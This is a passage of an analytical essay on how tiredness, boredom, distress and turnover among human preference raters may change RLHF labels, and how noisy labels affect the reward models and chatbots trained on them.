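Even a rater with every reason to work carefully may judge badly at the end of a ten-hour day. Raters can get tired within a session, bored after weeks of the same task, or distressed by material about violence, abuse or suicide. Most studies of tiredness and boredom involve people labelling images, medical scans or tweets, and their results conflict. There is good evidence that distressing material harms the people who work with it, but no published preference data yet show that it changes which answers raters choose.

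### How each could change a label

A tired rater may look for ways to read less, such as picking the longer answer, accepting the first answer if it seems good enough, or pressing the same button every time. If the software randomly decides which answer appears on the left, always pressing the left button produces random labels. Always picking the longer answer does more damage because it biases the data towards length.

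Showing raters the same pair of answers twice can identify those who always press the same button, but only if the answers swap sides the second time. Those raters then contradict their earlier label every time, whereas they would look perfectly consistent if the answers stayed in place.

A night's sleep should cure tiredness but not boredom, so a bored rater may take the same shortcuts as a tired one even when rested. Bored raters may also stop learning. If the developer revises its guidelines in week five, someone who has already labelled thousands of pairs might skim the new version and go on applying the old one. New raters normally improve with practice, so boredom could also show up as label quality that stays flat.

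Distress might distract raters, but it could also change which answers they prefer. A rater who has spent the morning reading messages from people in crisis might read the two answers to the nervous speaker carefully and prefer the warm one more strongly than before. Checks on effort would miss this change because the rater is still reading carefully.

### Tiredness within a session

For CIFAR-10H, a dataset of image labels, more than 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and ships. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) identified nine workers who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of the session. They looked for workers whose accuracy changed because they were designing a system that decides when to rely on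 a human expert and when to rely on a model.

Mou and colleagues chose these nine workers because their accuracy fell, so the result does not show how common such falls are. The falls may also be due to luck rather than fatigue. Among a thousand workers who steadily get 90% of images right, about seven would lose more than ten points between two sets of 100 images by luck alone. Counting the workers who improved by more than ten points would help test this, since luck should produce as many of those.

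A study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops gives stronger evidence that judgement changes over a few hours (Alshabibi and colleagues, 2020, cited by Mou and colleagues). Specificity, the share of healthy cases that the readers correctly cleared, was 82.7% early in the morning and 71.7% late in the morning. Reading a scan for small signs of disease is more like checking a long answer for mistakes than like recognising a cat. But the lower specificity could mean that the radiologists had become more cautious rather than less accurate, because calling back more patients wrongly alarms more healthy people but may also find more cancers.

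The only direct figures on fatigue in preference labelling come from Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*. Fifteen professional annotators worked in three groups of five. One group chose between two answers, another used a five-point scale, and the third moved sliders to show how much they supported and opposed each answer. Du reports that quality fell by 0.08 an hour with the two-way choice, 0.06 with the scale and 0.03 with the sliders, and concludes that the sliders reduce fatigue.

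These figures are too poorly explained to use. Du does not define quality where the results appear, or give the session length or any margin of error. If quality means agreement, which averaged 0.67 among those who only chose an answer, a loss of 0.08 an hour would bring it close to zero by the end of an eight-hour day. With only five people in a group, one person who tires quickly could also explain much of the difference.

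Even a good study of labelling sessions could underestimate tiredness if it counted only the time since the rater logged in. More than half of the data workers in the US survey had another job, so some may start labelling after a full day's work. Comparing their first and last hours could then show little change because they were tired throughout.

### Change over weeks

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a short training round, the students worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets between March and May. Their chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, which at first looks like a clear long-term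 decline.

The students also began to give the same label more times in a row. The average run rose from about 1.4–1.5 labels during training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, although the rise was consistent for only two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues see this as a sign that those two had begun to label without much thought.

But careful labelling can produce runs of this length. If tweets arrive in random order and a rater gives label i to a share pᵢ of them, the average run is

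1 / (1 − Σpᵢ²).

In the finished dataset, about 15% of tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives an average run of 1.6 identical labels. If 60% were negative and a third neutral, the average would be 1.9. The longer runs could therefore come from a different mix of tweets, or from students changing where they drew the line between negative and neutral, which they disagreed about far more than any other.

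Preference labelling allows a cleaner test. If the software randomises which side each answer appears on, careful raters should press each button about half the time, whatever kind of answer they like. A rater who presses the left button without reading on a fifth of pairs will press it 60% of the time overall. About 270 labels would be enough to tell this rater from a careful one, with a 5% chance of flagging a careful rater and a 5% chance of missing the careless one. The developer already has those labels, so the check takes almost no extra work, though it cannot detect a rater who always picks the longer answer.

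The Setswana students' speed was a poor guide to their agreement. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine seconds by the sixth batch, but the students sped up most early on, while agreement was still high. At least some of that early gain probably came from practice. Agreement dropped most sharply between the fourth and fifth batches, when speed had levelled off.

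Agreement depended much more on whether the students labelled a tweet at the same time:

| Time between the first and last student's label | Tweets | Agreement, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who worked at the same time had similar energy levels and a similar sense of borderline cases. That does not easily explain why agreement was so much lower when students worked half an hour apart, or why it was no worse when they worked several hours apart. Another explanation is that the students sometimes sat together and talked. The software hid their labels from one another, but three people who stay within a minute of each other over hundreds of tweets may well be in the same room. If they did confer, that inflated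 the early agreement, and part of the later fall happened because they stopped working side by side.

The fifth batch also coincided with assignment deadlines and tests, and the seventh overlapped with preparation for the end of the semester, so the students may have been tired from studying rather than labelling. The study is therefore good evidence that agreement can fall over a long project, but much weaker evidence that labelling itself tired the students. Abdulmumin and colleagues note that agreement also fell from batch to batch in an earlier project in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, but the researchers on that project did not look for the cause.

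### Evidence that judgements stay stable

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, found much less change in judgements of taste, which, like preference labels, have no correct answer. Two of the researchers read 1,000 sentences from scientific papers that contained the phrase "rather than" and marked whether each use annoyed them. Each also saw 80 of the sentences a second time, without being told which.

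The two readers gave the same label on 76% and 84% of the repeats. Few labels changed to or from "annoying". For one reader, three changed to it and four changed from it. Across successive fifths of that reader's work, the share marked "annoying" was 6%, 11%, 10%, 12% and 8%. The rate did not keep rising, although the reader felt that the phrase was becoming more irritating with each encounter. Raters' reports that they are getting worse or harsher may also be a poor guide to their labels.

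The second reader's judgements changed between sittings. In sentences from 2026 papers, this reader marked 5.6% of uses as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, on a different day, with no clear trend within either batch. In a later set that also included papers written by language models, the first reader marked about 18% of the 2026 uses as annoying, up from 11.5%, while the second marked 5%, down from 8.3%. Opposite shifts like these would partly cancel if a developer pooled the labels, but a shift shared by all raters would not.

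This is encouraging, but two researchers working on their own paper are probably more motivated than most paid raters. The repeats also cannot separate fatigue from ordinary inconsistency, because the readers made none of them while still fresh.

What raters have just seen may also change their judgements. Beck and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, found that people's labels for tweets depended on where the tweets appeared in the sequence. Zamaraeva and colleagues describe a related result by Levari and colleagues (2018), who found that when members of a category become rare, people widen the category to include things they would once have left out, even if researchers warn them or pay them not to. As a chatbot improves and rude answers become rare, raters might therefore start to count merely blunt answers as rude, even if they are neither tired nor distressed.

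The largest study, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2017), also found that the quality of workers' output hardly changed over time. It analysed about nine million annotations by Mechanical Turk workers, some of whom had repeated the same kind of task for weeks or months. A worker's first five tasks were enough to predict later quality. A sample that large should reveal even a small general decline, so the study is strong evidence that long repetition does not inevitably make people careless. However, most of the tasks involved images, where quality is easier to check than it is for a preference between two competent answers.

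### Who stays long enough to measure

Long-term raters' work may look stable because the raters whose work got worse have left. Suppose 100 raters each judge 90% of pairs with care at first. After a month, 50 of them are still as careful, but the other 50 are bored and judge only 60% with care. If 40 of the bored raters quit, the 60 who remain judge 85% of pairs with care on average. A manager would see a drop of five points, but if everyone had stayed, the average would have dropped 15 points, to 75%.

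Following the same people over time does not solve the problem, because a study that includes only raters who stayed for three months will consist mainly of those who did not get bored, and could find no decline. The developer still has the labels that the bored raters who left made in their last days on the project, and may also have to train replacements.

Hata and colleagues saw some of this selection directly. They varied the quality threshold for the client to accept work, and found that workers did not adjust their effort to it. Workers who already met the threshold carried on as before, and those who did not tended to leave.

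The stability that Hata and colleagues found probably applies better to casual platform work than to full-time rating jobs. A worker on Mechanical Turk can drop one task and take another within minutes, whereas a rater with a full-time contract at an outsourcing firm may stay long after losing interest because they need the income. A study of full-time raters should recruit everyone at the start, keep the final sessions of those who leave, and compare each person's last labels with their earlier ones.

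### Do breaks and variety help?

In *And Now for Something Completely Different*, Dai and colleagues (2015) inserted short, entertaining diversions into long, monotonous online jobs. Workers who got the diversions were significantly more likely to keep working, and the quality of their work was about the same.

Breaks may improve judgement even though the measured quality did not change, because they also affect who stays. In the example above, suppose that regular breaks keep all 50 bored raters on the project and raise their careful share from 60% to 75%. The overall average is then 82.5%, lower than the 85% without breaks, even though the breaks made every bored rater more careful. An experiment that compares averages among those still working could therefore miss a benefit, or even appear to show harm. To avoid this, researchers would have to compare people of the same kind, for instance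 by measuring everyone before anyone has had time to leave.

Raters may skip optional unpaid breaks because they lose money by stopping, especially where other people quickly take the remaining tasks. Someone who earns 50 cents for each two-minute comparison loses $2.50 during a ten-minute break. A fair trial of breaks would therefore pay raters for that time.

Varying the task might also relieve boredom. For example, a developer could alternate comparisons of short pieces of advice with comparisons of long factual answers. But raters who switch tasks have to remember more than one set of guidelines, and they may lose some of the skill that practice brings each time they switch. Preference labelling already has some variety because every prompt is different, so the gain could be smaller than in a job like drawing boxes around cars all day.

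### What studies of moderators show

Content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules, see much of the same material as raters who work on safety. A survey of moderators by Spence and colleagues (2024), *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being*, found that those more often exposed to distressing content reported more psychological distress and more symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) also points to evidence of high daily volumes, little mental-health support and pressure to keep working while distressed.

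This research shows that moderation can put people under lasting strain, but it mostly measures how moderators feel, not whether the strain changes their decisions. Even a study that linked distress to worse moderation would not settle whether distress affects preference labels, because a rater choosing between two kind replies has to rely more on taste than a moderator applying a written rule.

The strain could affect preference labels in two ways. Vendors may move people between preference work and moderation or safety labelling, so that distress from one job carries over into the other. Some preference prompts are also distressing, because users write to chatbots about abuse, self-harm and grief. Distress carried over from another assignment should change a rater's labels after they return to preference work, whereas distress from the prompts should change them during a session as upsetting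 prompts build up.

Nobody has published figures on how many preference raters also do safety work. In the Kenyan survey, at least 53 of the 134 respondents must have both labelled data and moderated content, but the results do not show how many of those 53 compared chatbot answers.

### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained strain shifts raters' preferences towards answers that acknowledge the user's feelings at once, validate them unconditionally, mirror the user's emotion, and stay with it for a long time before offering advice. They call this style "survival level emotional authenticity".

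Their argument draws on two ideas from psychology. People often treat their mood as information about what they are judging, so a distressed rater may think an answer is better because it is comforting. Distress also makes people seek closeness and safety, so a distressed rater might dislike a reply that moves quickly to practical steps. In the nervous speaker example, a strained rater would be more likely to choose the warm answer and might prefer a version without the practice run.

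In one of their illustrations, they assume that raters make a fifth of all labels under strain, and that strain makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. Nobody has measured either figure. Under these assumptions, raters choose the validating answer three percentage points more often overall. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove this shift, which could pass into the reward model.

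Ordinary quality checks might even show the change as an improvement. If 75% of raters would normally choose the warm answer and strain raises that to 90%, the chance that two careful raters agree rises from 62.5% to 82%. If all the raters work for the same vendor on the same prompts, a manager might take the higher agreement as proof that training had worked.

### What the hypothesis predicts

Only one of the five predictions is about raters themselves. It is that their preference for unconditionally validating answers should grow steadily as they see more distressing content. Testing this prediction requires records of what each rater saw and when, which only developers and vendors have.

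The other four predictions concern trained models:

- The validating style should be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral requests for information.
- Models trained with different raters, under different conditions, should differ most on prompts about trauma and least on neutral ones.
- On distressing prompts, affected models should spend more of their answers on validation and less on redirecting the user to advice or help.
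- When a prompt is on the border between a safety refusal and emotional support, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models should lean towards support instead of a stock refusal.

These predictions would be easier for outsiders to test, but they are much less informative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk compare them with a model that has become warmer by the same amount on every kind of prompt, which few developers would want. A company that deliberately trains its chatbot to comfort grieving users and answer tax questions plainly would produce the first pattern even if its raters were well rested. Differences in guidelines or safety rules could produce the other three. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that patterns in a model's answers cannot by themselves show that raters' distress caused them.

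Their planned pilot would compare three successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model, on 200 prompts. It could show whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable, but it too could not test how strain affects people, because GPT-4o, not human raters, supplied the preference ratings for the new comparisons used to train Tülu 3.

Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Someone who reads 50 messages a day from people in danger may come to see a nervous speaker's panic as trivial and choose the blunt answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict the opposite, but this response would fit the general finding that people judge each case against the others they have seen. Some raters might also grow numb to all emotional language. If strain shifts raters' judgements in different directions, the effects could largely cancel in the pooled data while making individual labels less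 reliable.

Survivorship also makes the prediction about raters harder to test. Only people who stay can build up months of exposure, and the most distressed may leave early. Researchers who compare veterans with newcomers could then miss a strong effect on those who left. They could also find an effect where there is none, if people who like emotional conversations are more willing to stay on such projects.

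An experiment would avoid this by assigning the exposure at random. One group of raters could spend an hour on distressing prompts and another on neutral ones, before both judged the same pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer would validate the user at length and the other would soon turn to advice. If strain raised the share of labels favouring the validating answer from 50% to 65%, about 170 labels in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. More labels would be needed if each rater supplied many of them. But researchers would have to upset people on purpose, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say any such study needs ethical review.

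A developer could test whether recent exposure to distressing prompts changes raters' choices without exposing anyone to extra harm. If its software already assigns prompts in random order, some raters will by chance see several distressing prompts in a row just before an ordinary pair of responses, and others will see none. The developer could then compare the two groups' choices on that pair. This would not measure the effect of months of such work. To measure that, the developer would need to vary raters' assignments at random for weeks and keep track of who quits.

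## What happens to the labels when raters leave and are replaced?

New raters can change the labels even if everyone on the team is rested and careful. They still have to learn the guidelines, they missed their colleagues' earlier decisions about hard cases, and they may prefer different kinds of answer. Training overcomes the inexperience, but it can't pass on decisions that nobody wrote down, and it doesn't give newcomers their predecessors' tastes.

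### Inexperience and lost rulings

Each newcomer's inexperience is temporary, but a team that keeps losing people always has some beginners. Suppose a new rater at first misapplies the guidelines on an extra 20% of pairs, and practice cuts this excess to about 37% of its previous level every T weeks. If raters stay L weeks on average, are equally likely to leave in any week, and the company fills each place at once, the average excess across the team is

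20% × T / (T + L).

With T = 2, the excess is 0.8% if raters stay for 50 weeks on average, 4% if they stay for eight, and 10% if they stay for two. The inputs are invented, but the formula shows why turnover harms short projects most. If newcomers all misread a rule in the same way, their errors will also bias the labels.

When raters are replaced, the loss of spoken rulings about the guidelines is harder to notice. Suppose the guidelines tell raters to prefer supportive answers, and someone asks whether telling a nervous speaker to get some sleep is supportive or dismissive. The team leader says on a call that it is supportive. Everyone on the call follows that ruling, but a rater who joins a month later has never heard of it and may choose the other answer after reading the guidelines just as carefully.

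*Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020), a guide based on a workshop for more than 30 project managers at Bloomberg, recommends putting all such guidance in writing or on video, so that people who join at different times get the same training. It also recommends dating every change to the guidelines, to show which labels followed the old rule. But it warns that answering raters' questions as they work may taint the results when a task calls for subjective judgement. A developer therefore has to decide whether "get some sleep" is a matter for the guidelines or for each rater's own taste, in which case the team leader should not have ruled on it.

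### How new raters can make a model look worse

Suppose that on a typical pair, 60% of the original raters prefer the longer answer, and that this is equally true of those who leave and those who stay. Only 45% of the replacements prefer it. Once half the team is new, the share of labels favouring the longer answer is

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 45% = 52.5%.

No rater has changed their mind, and the usual checks would detect almost nothing. Raters still repeat their own earlier choices and answer gold questions correctly, and agreement between two raters falls only from 52% to about 50%.

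Suppose a developer compares its chatbot with an older model every month, and the chatbot's answers are always longer. If a change of raters lowers the chatbot's win rate from 60% to 52.5%, the developer may conclude that the latest version is worse. New raters can also make a model look better, and Anthropic's researchers suspected that this explained some of the gains in their 2022 study.

The developer can tell the two explanations apart by keeping some pairs from the first month and asking both the raters who stayed and each new group to label them again. The table shows how often raters would choose the chatbot's longer answer in three cases that produce the same drop in the monthly win rate.

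| What changed | Raters who stayed, old pairs | New raters, old pairs | Whole team, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the chatbot's answers | 60% | 60% | 52.5% |
| Only the mix of raters | 60% | 45% | 52.5% |
| Only the standard everyone applies | 52.5% | 52.5% | 52.5% |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to guard against labels changing over time. A fixed set of items that raters label repeatedly could serve as both. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish lasting differences between raters from changes within one rater. Comparing labels on the fixed set over time can separate the two, because only changes within raters would alter the labels of those who stayed.

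Comparing the new raters directly with the old ones takes far fewer labels than comparing the whole team before and after the replacements. About 170 labels from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 60% and 45% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the fall from 60% to 52.5% in the pooled labels would take nearly 700 labels from before and as many from after.

The fixed set does not show why new raters differ. If the gap closes after a few weeks, inexperience probably caused it. If it persists, the developer could give a random half of the new raters a written list of past rulings. If only that half's labels then move towards the old team's, not knowing the rulings was at least part of the cause. Any gap that remains even with the list probably reflects differences in taste, in which case neither group is wrong.

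The number of raters who leave can be a poor guide to how much the labels will change, because some raters produce far more labels than others. The five busiest WebGPT contractors supplied an average of roughly 10% of the data each. If one of them chose the longer answer 80% of the time and was replaced by someone who chose it 30% of the time, the overall rate of choosing the longer answer would fall by five percentage points.

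The mix of raters can also change when nobody leaves. On the communications expert's project, the workforce tripled soon after she joined. If the newcomers had differed from the original raters as in the example, and everyone had done the same amount of work, the rate would have fallen from 60% to 50%.

### Evidence on newcomers

Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen (2024), in *What's Mine becomes Yours*, found that workers who joined their study later needed more time in training and passed fewer of its checks than those who joined first. The researchers could not explain why. The workers, recruited on Prolific, had to decide whether a news interviewer had paraphrased a guest, and to highlight the words involved. Everyone first took a training session, meant to last 15 minutes, that tested their attention and comprehension. The difference appeared among workers labeling one set of 100 exchanges,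 who took the training on six different days in June 2023.

Perhaps the most eager and experienced workers on Prolific take up new studies first. If so, a company that keeps recruiting from the same pool may get weaker replacements each round. But the days may also have differed in other ways, such as the other work available, and nobody assigned workers to days at random. Wegmann and colleagues recruited everyone at once for their later sets, which avoided the problem without identifying its cause.

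The training kept most of this effect out of the finished data, because people who failed a check did not go on to the main task. But it made each successful recruit expensive, since 95 of the 347 people who started the training gave up and 126 failed a check. At that rate, a company would have to start about 28 people to find ten replacements. The checks could show whether a newcomer understood what a paraphrase was because they had correct answers, but no such check can show whether a newcomer's taste in advice matches that of the person who left.

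Engineers have noticed labels drifting when teams change, but there is little published evidence. For *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems*, Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 35 interviews with people who build such systems, and one interviewee described labels drifting as new people replaced team members. In another interview study, *The Grind for Good Data* (2022), practitioners stressed constant, quick communication as the way to keep labels consistent when guidelines change often. Neither study shows how far the labels drifted. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) says that research on changing data has not adequately addressed drift in manual labelling. It links this drift to the task and to annotators' mental states, an explanation that fits fatigue better than turnover.

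Difallah, Catasta and colleagues (2014), in *Scaling-Up the Crowd*, measured how Mechanical Turk workers changed with practice. In one job, 50 workers could each sort up to 50 photographs of butterflies into six kinds, with Wikipedia pages to help them. They spent much longer on the first photographs than on the last.

The workers do not seem to have become more accurate. Those who left early and those who stayed had about the same accuracy on average, though the early leavers varied more. None of those who did most of the photographs had low accuracy, perhaps because people who were doing badly gave up. If preference raters behave similarly, losing someone in the first few days may do little harm to label quality, while someone who leaves after months is more likely to have been reliable. But this result comes from a single batch of a task with correct answers.

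### Paying people to stay

Difallah and colleagues mainly wanted to find ways of paying workers that kept them working longer. They compared different ways of dividing the same bonus budget: equal bonuses for every task, bonuses that rose or fell as the worker went on, random bonuses, and lump sums at set milestones. They tested these on the butterfly job and two others, matching product names and finding customer-service phone numbers. In all three jobs, milestone bonuses kept the most workers to the end and equal bonuses did poorly. Falling bonuses did better than equal or rising ones on the butterfly job, where the early photographs took the most effort.

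In another experiment, workers corrected up to ten English essays for 20 cents each. Some could also earn bonuses of 20 cents after the third essay, 40 cents after the sixth and 80 cents after the tenth, for a total of $3.40. Another version paid a flat 34 cents an essay, or the same total for all ten. Over five runs, the flat rate attracted more workers and got the essays finished sooner, but workers offered bonuses each corrected more essays on average. A company that wants to keep its raters may therefore do better to spend money on bonuses for staying than on a higher basic rate, which may mostly bring in new people.

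However, these jobs were very short. Fifty butterfly photographs take less than 13 minutes at an average of 15 seconds each, and 20 phone numbers take 26 minutes. A bonus that persuades someone to do ten more photographs may do little to keep a rater for another three months.

Retention bonuses could even make labels worse. A bonus that depends only on the number of labels completed gives careless raters who might otherwise have left a reason to stay. Linking the bonus to results on repeated pairs or gold questions would reduce this risk, but the bonus would then be subject to the weaknesses of those checks.

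### How long do preference raters stay?

There seem to be no published figures on turnover among preference raters. Tseng and colleagues say that online crowd workers turn over quickly and may need close checking throughout a project, while vendors' staff and full-time employees usually stay longer. They recommend making at least 5% of the work gold questions, and more when the workers are inexperienced. Their guide predates the InstructGPT work by two years.

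Individual accounts vary too much to suggest how long raters typically stay. One Sama worker had been there for more than a decade, while the communications expert left her project after a little over two months. A useful figure would be the share of each month's labels that came from raters with less than, say, four weeks on the project. Developers or their vendors could calculate this from records they already need for paying raters.

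### When the client ends the work

Raters often leave because a client withdraws the work. Sama's April 2026 layoffs covered 1,108 workers in Nairobi, most of them on a project that Meta had ended, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026). One of them, whom Arends calls Grace, said the queues had emptied once before. Meta had cleared all the work from them in February, around midnight on the day a Swedish newspaper published an exposé about the intimate footage that Meta's glasses captured. In November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama was closing down.

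Job cuts can remove supervisors along with raters. A Kannada-language report by Asianet News (2026) said the data company Innodata had dismissed more than 550 people in India in late October. It also described cuts in the Philippines that included raters, quality specialists and team leaders. Innodata had not confirmed the numbers or given a reason. If the report is right, some of the people who knew how hard cases had been decided left at the same time as the raters who applied those decisions.

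Nothing is publicly known about how these cuts affected any client's labels. None of the reports compares labels made before and after the cuts or identifies who took over the work, if anyone did. Most of the Sama work was probably not preference labelling. The Mercor specialists whose projects stopped after two days or two weeks did not say what happened to the labels from those projects.

A mass layoff should affect labels differently from ordinary resignations. Bored raters may be the first to resign, whereas a layoff removes careful and careless raters alike. It also leaves newcomers with no experienced colleagues to ask, and the developer with nobody from the old team to relabel the fixed pairs. A developer who wants to compare the two teams therefore has to collect the old team's labels on those pairs before ending the contract.

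### The case for some turnover

Keeping the same team also causes problems, most obviously that the labels record the tastes of a few people. Wegmann and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier set of paraphrase labels, made by six experts who might not have captured the full complexity of the task. They collected up to 21 judgements on each exchange instead, and in one case nine of 20 people saw a paraphrase. Six people could easily have split four to two on that exchange, or even agreed unanimously.

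Replacing raters makes the combined data more representative but makes it harder to compare one month with another. Suppose raters vary in how often they choose the longer answer, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The average for a team of 20 randomly chosen raters will typically differ from that of the whole rater pool by about 15/√20, or 3.4 points. If the company replaces the whole team every three months, 80 people contribute over a year, and the error in the year's average falls to about 1.7 points. But two successive teams will typically differ from each other by 4.7 points, even if the chatbot stays the same.

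This benefit depends on where the new raters come from. If the company always hires young graduates from one city, replacing them every three months will average out their individual tastes but not the tastes they share.

Long service may also make raters conform. Raters who have worked for a client for a year know which labels lead to complaints, and may stop giving them even when those labels match their preferences. Tseng and colleagues warn that collaboration biases subjective work, and that colleagues with the same level of experience can reinforce one another's misunderstandings. A newcomer who has not picked up these habits may judge more like an ordinary user.

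Nobody seems to have tested whether preference raters move closer to the developer's taste the longer they stay. The large study of Mechanical Turk workers found that quality hardly changed over time, but it measured accuracy on images, which people can maintain while learning which kind of advice a client likes. A developer could use the fixed pairs to check whether long-serving raters' labels move towards those of its own staff. It would have to limit the test to raters who had received no new guidelines in the meantime, since new guidelines could cause the same shift.

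Turnover may also benefit raters who leave for better jobs, whatever its effect on the labels. *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) reports that Sama, then called Samasource, said it wanted workers to move on within two years and that their incomes were four times as high after four years.

A developer can get a wider range of tastes without replacing raters. It could hire 80 people at the start and give each a quarter of the hours for a year, instead of employing four successive teams of 20 for three months each. Each rater would label as many pairs as before, and the mix of tastes would stay the same from month to month. But each would earn a quarter as much per month, so some would probably leave for better-paid work.

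## How do worse labels change the trained model?

Careless labels do the most damage when the errors favour one kind of answer, such as longer ones. Random errors usually leave the better answer with the higher score, though by a smaller margin. Researchers have tested random errors many times by flipping labels, but those flips may not resemble the mistakes of tired or underpaid raters.

### Random errors shrink the gaps between scores

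A rater at η = 0.8 guesses on 20% of pairs, and half of those guesses match the label the rater would have given with care. This has the same effect as flipping 10% of a careful rater's labels at random. If 75% of people prefer the warm answer to the blunt one, only 70% of the labels will favour it, as in the earlier example.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that one is preferred to the other. If errors lower the share of labels favoring the warm answer from 75% to 70%, the difference falls from ln(75/25) = 1.10 to ln(70/30) = 0.85. The warm answer still scores higher, but the gap is too small, and collecting more labels doesn't correct it because the fitted difference approaches 0.85 rather than 1.10.

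| People who prefer the better answer | Labels favouring it at η = 0.8 | Score gap with careful labels | Score gap at η = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 75% | 70% | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 82% | 2.20 | 1.52 |
| 99% | 89% | 4.60 | 2.11 |

The reward gap shrinks most for clear preferences. Even if everyone agreed on a pair, only 90% of the labels would favour the better answer, so the gap could never exceed 2.20. Suppose 99% of people would reject an answer that encourages a user to hurt himself. A reward model trained on these labels would penalise that answer only about as much as a model trained on careful labels would penalise an answer that 11% of people like.

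For ordinary pairs, the smaller gap may hardly change what the trained model writes. The best policy under the penalised objective multiplies the starting model's odds of writing the preferred answer rather than the other by exp(gap/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model. Suppose β is 0.1 and the starting model is equally likely to write the warm answer or the blunt one. The odds of the warm answer become about 59,000 to 1 with careful labels and 4,800 to 1 with careless ones, so the model would almost always write the warm answer either way. Real training stops well short of this optimum, and a smaller gap could slow it down.

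Random errors do more harm when labels are scarce. On an evenly matched pair, the information in each label is proportional to η², so 100 labels at η = 0.8 carry about as much information as 64 careful ones. With too few labels, the wrong answer may rank higher by chance.

### What happens when researchers flip labels

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how much quality a model loses as the share of wrong labels rises. Their model, small for its time at 770 million parameters, had to summarise Reddit posts or reply helpfully in a conversation. It wrote eight answers to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. A larger reward model then chose the better answer in each pair. Researchers call this stand-in for human judgement a gold reward model, a term unrelated to gold questions.

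They corrupted between 5% and 50% of the gold model's labels and trained the small model directly on the result. Then they counted how often the gold model scored the trained model's answers above those of the starting model. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another ten percentage points of errors lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model when 45% of the labels were wrong, but made it worse at 50%.

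The experiment compared three kinds of label error: flips that were equally likely on every pair of answers, flips that were more common on close pairs, and flips caused by random mistakes in the answers' scores. All three did about the same harm at the same error rate. None of them consistently favoured one kind of answer, so the experiment does not show whether the direction of errors matters.

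A later mathematical analysis, *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025), helps explain why the first errors do so little harm. It covers models that learn directly from labelled pairs over a limited number of training steps. If the examples fall into two clearly separate groups in the model's internal representation, the model's error rate stays near zero until the share of flipped labels approaches 50%. The gap between 50% and the share the model can tolerate shrinks roughly as √(log N / N), where N is the number of labels, so going from 1,000 labels to 100,000 cuts the gap to about an eighth. When the groups overlap more, the model needs many more labels to tolerate the same share of errors.

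Im and Li tested the theory on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, using statements that either fit or do not fit a given persona. Those two groups are easier to tell apart than two competent pieces of advice, so labeling errors probably do more harm in preference data than in this test.

The largest and most recent of these experiments is by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and trained much smaller reward models on the labels. To test a reward model, they had it pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, then scored its choices with the gold model. They also repeated the test with random errors in 33.6% of the labels.

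They found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of labelled pairs and K is how far the developer lets the model move from its starting point. The pattern in M held with the noisy labels too, although the fit was slightly looser. On this curve, going from 30,000 labels to 300,000 adds a little less than going from 3,000 to 30,000 did.

Because the model improves this slowly as labels are added, losing some of them does little harm. Suppose carelessness at η = 0.8 reduces 300,000 labels to the equivalent of 192,000, as it would on evenly matched pairs. On the fitted curve, the model would lose about 6% of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 labels. This figure is rough, because errors might also lower the whole curve. The errors Aouad and colleagues introduced were also fairly mild, because they fell mostly on close pairs, where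 picking the worse answer does little harm, whereas a rater who clicks at random gets clear pairs wrong as often as close ones.

### What a 30% error rate says about raters

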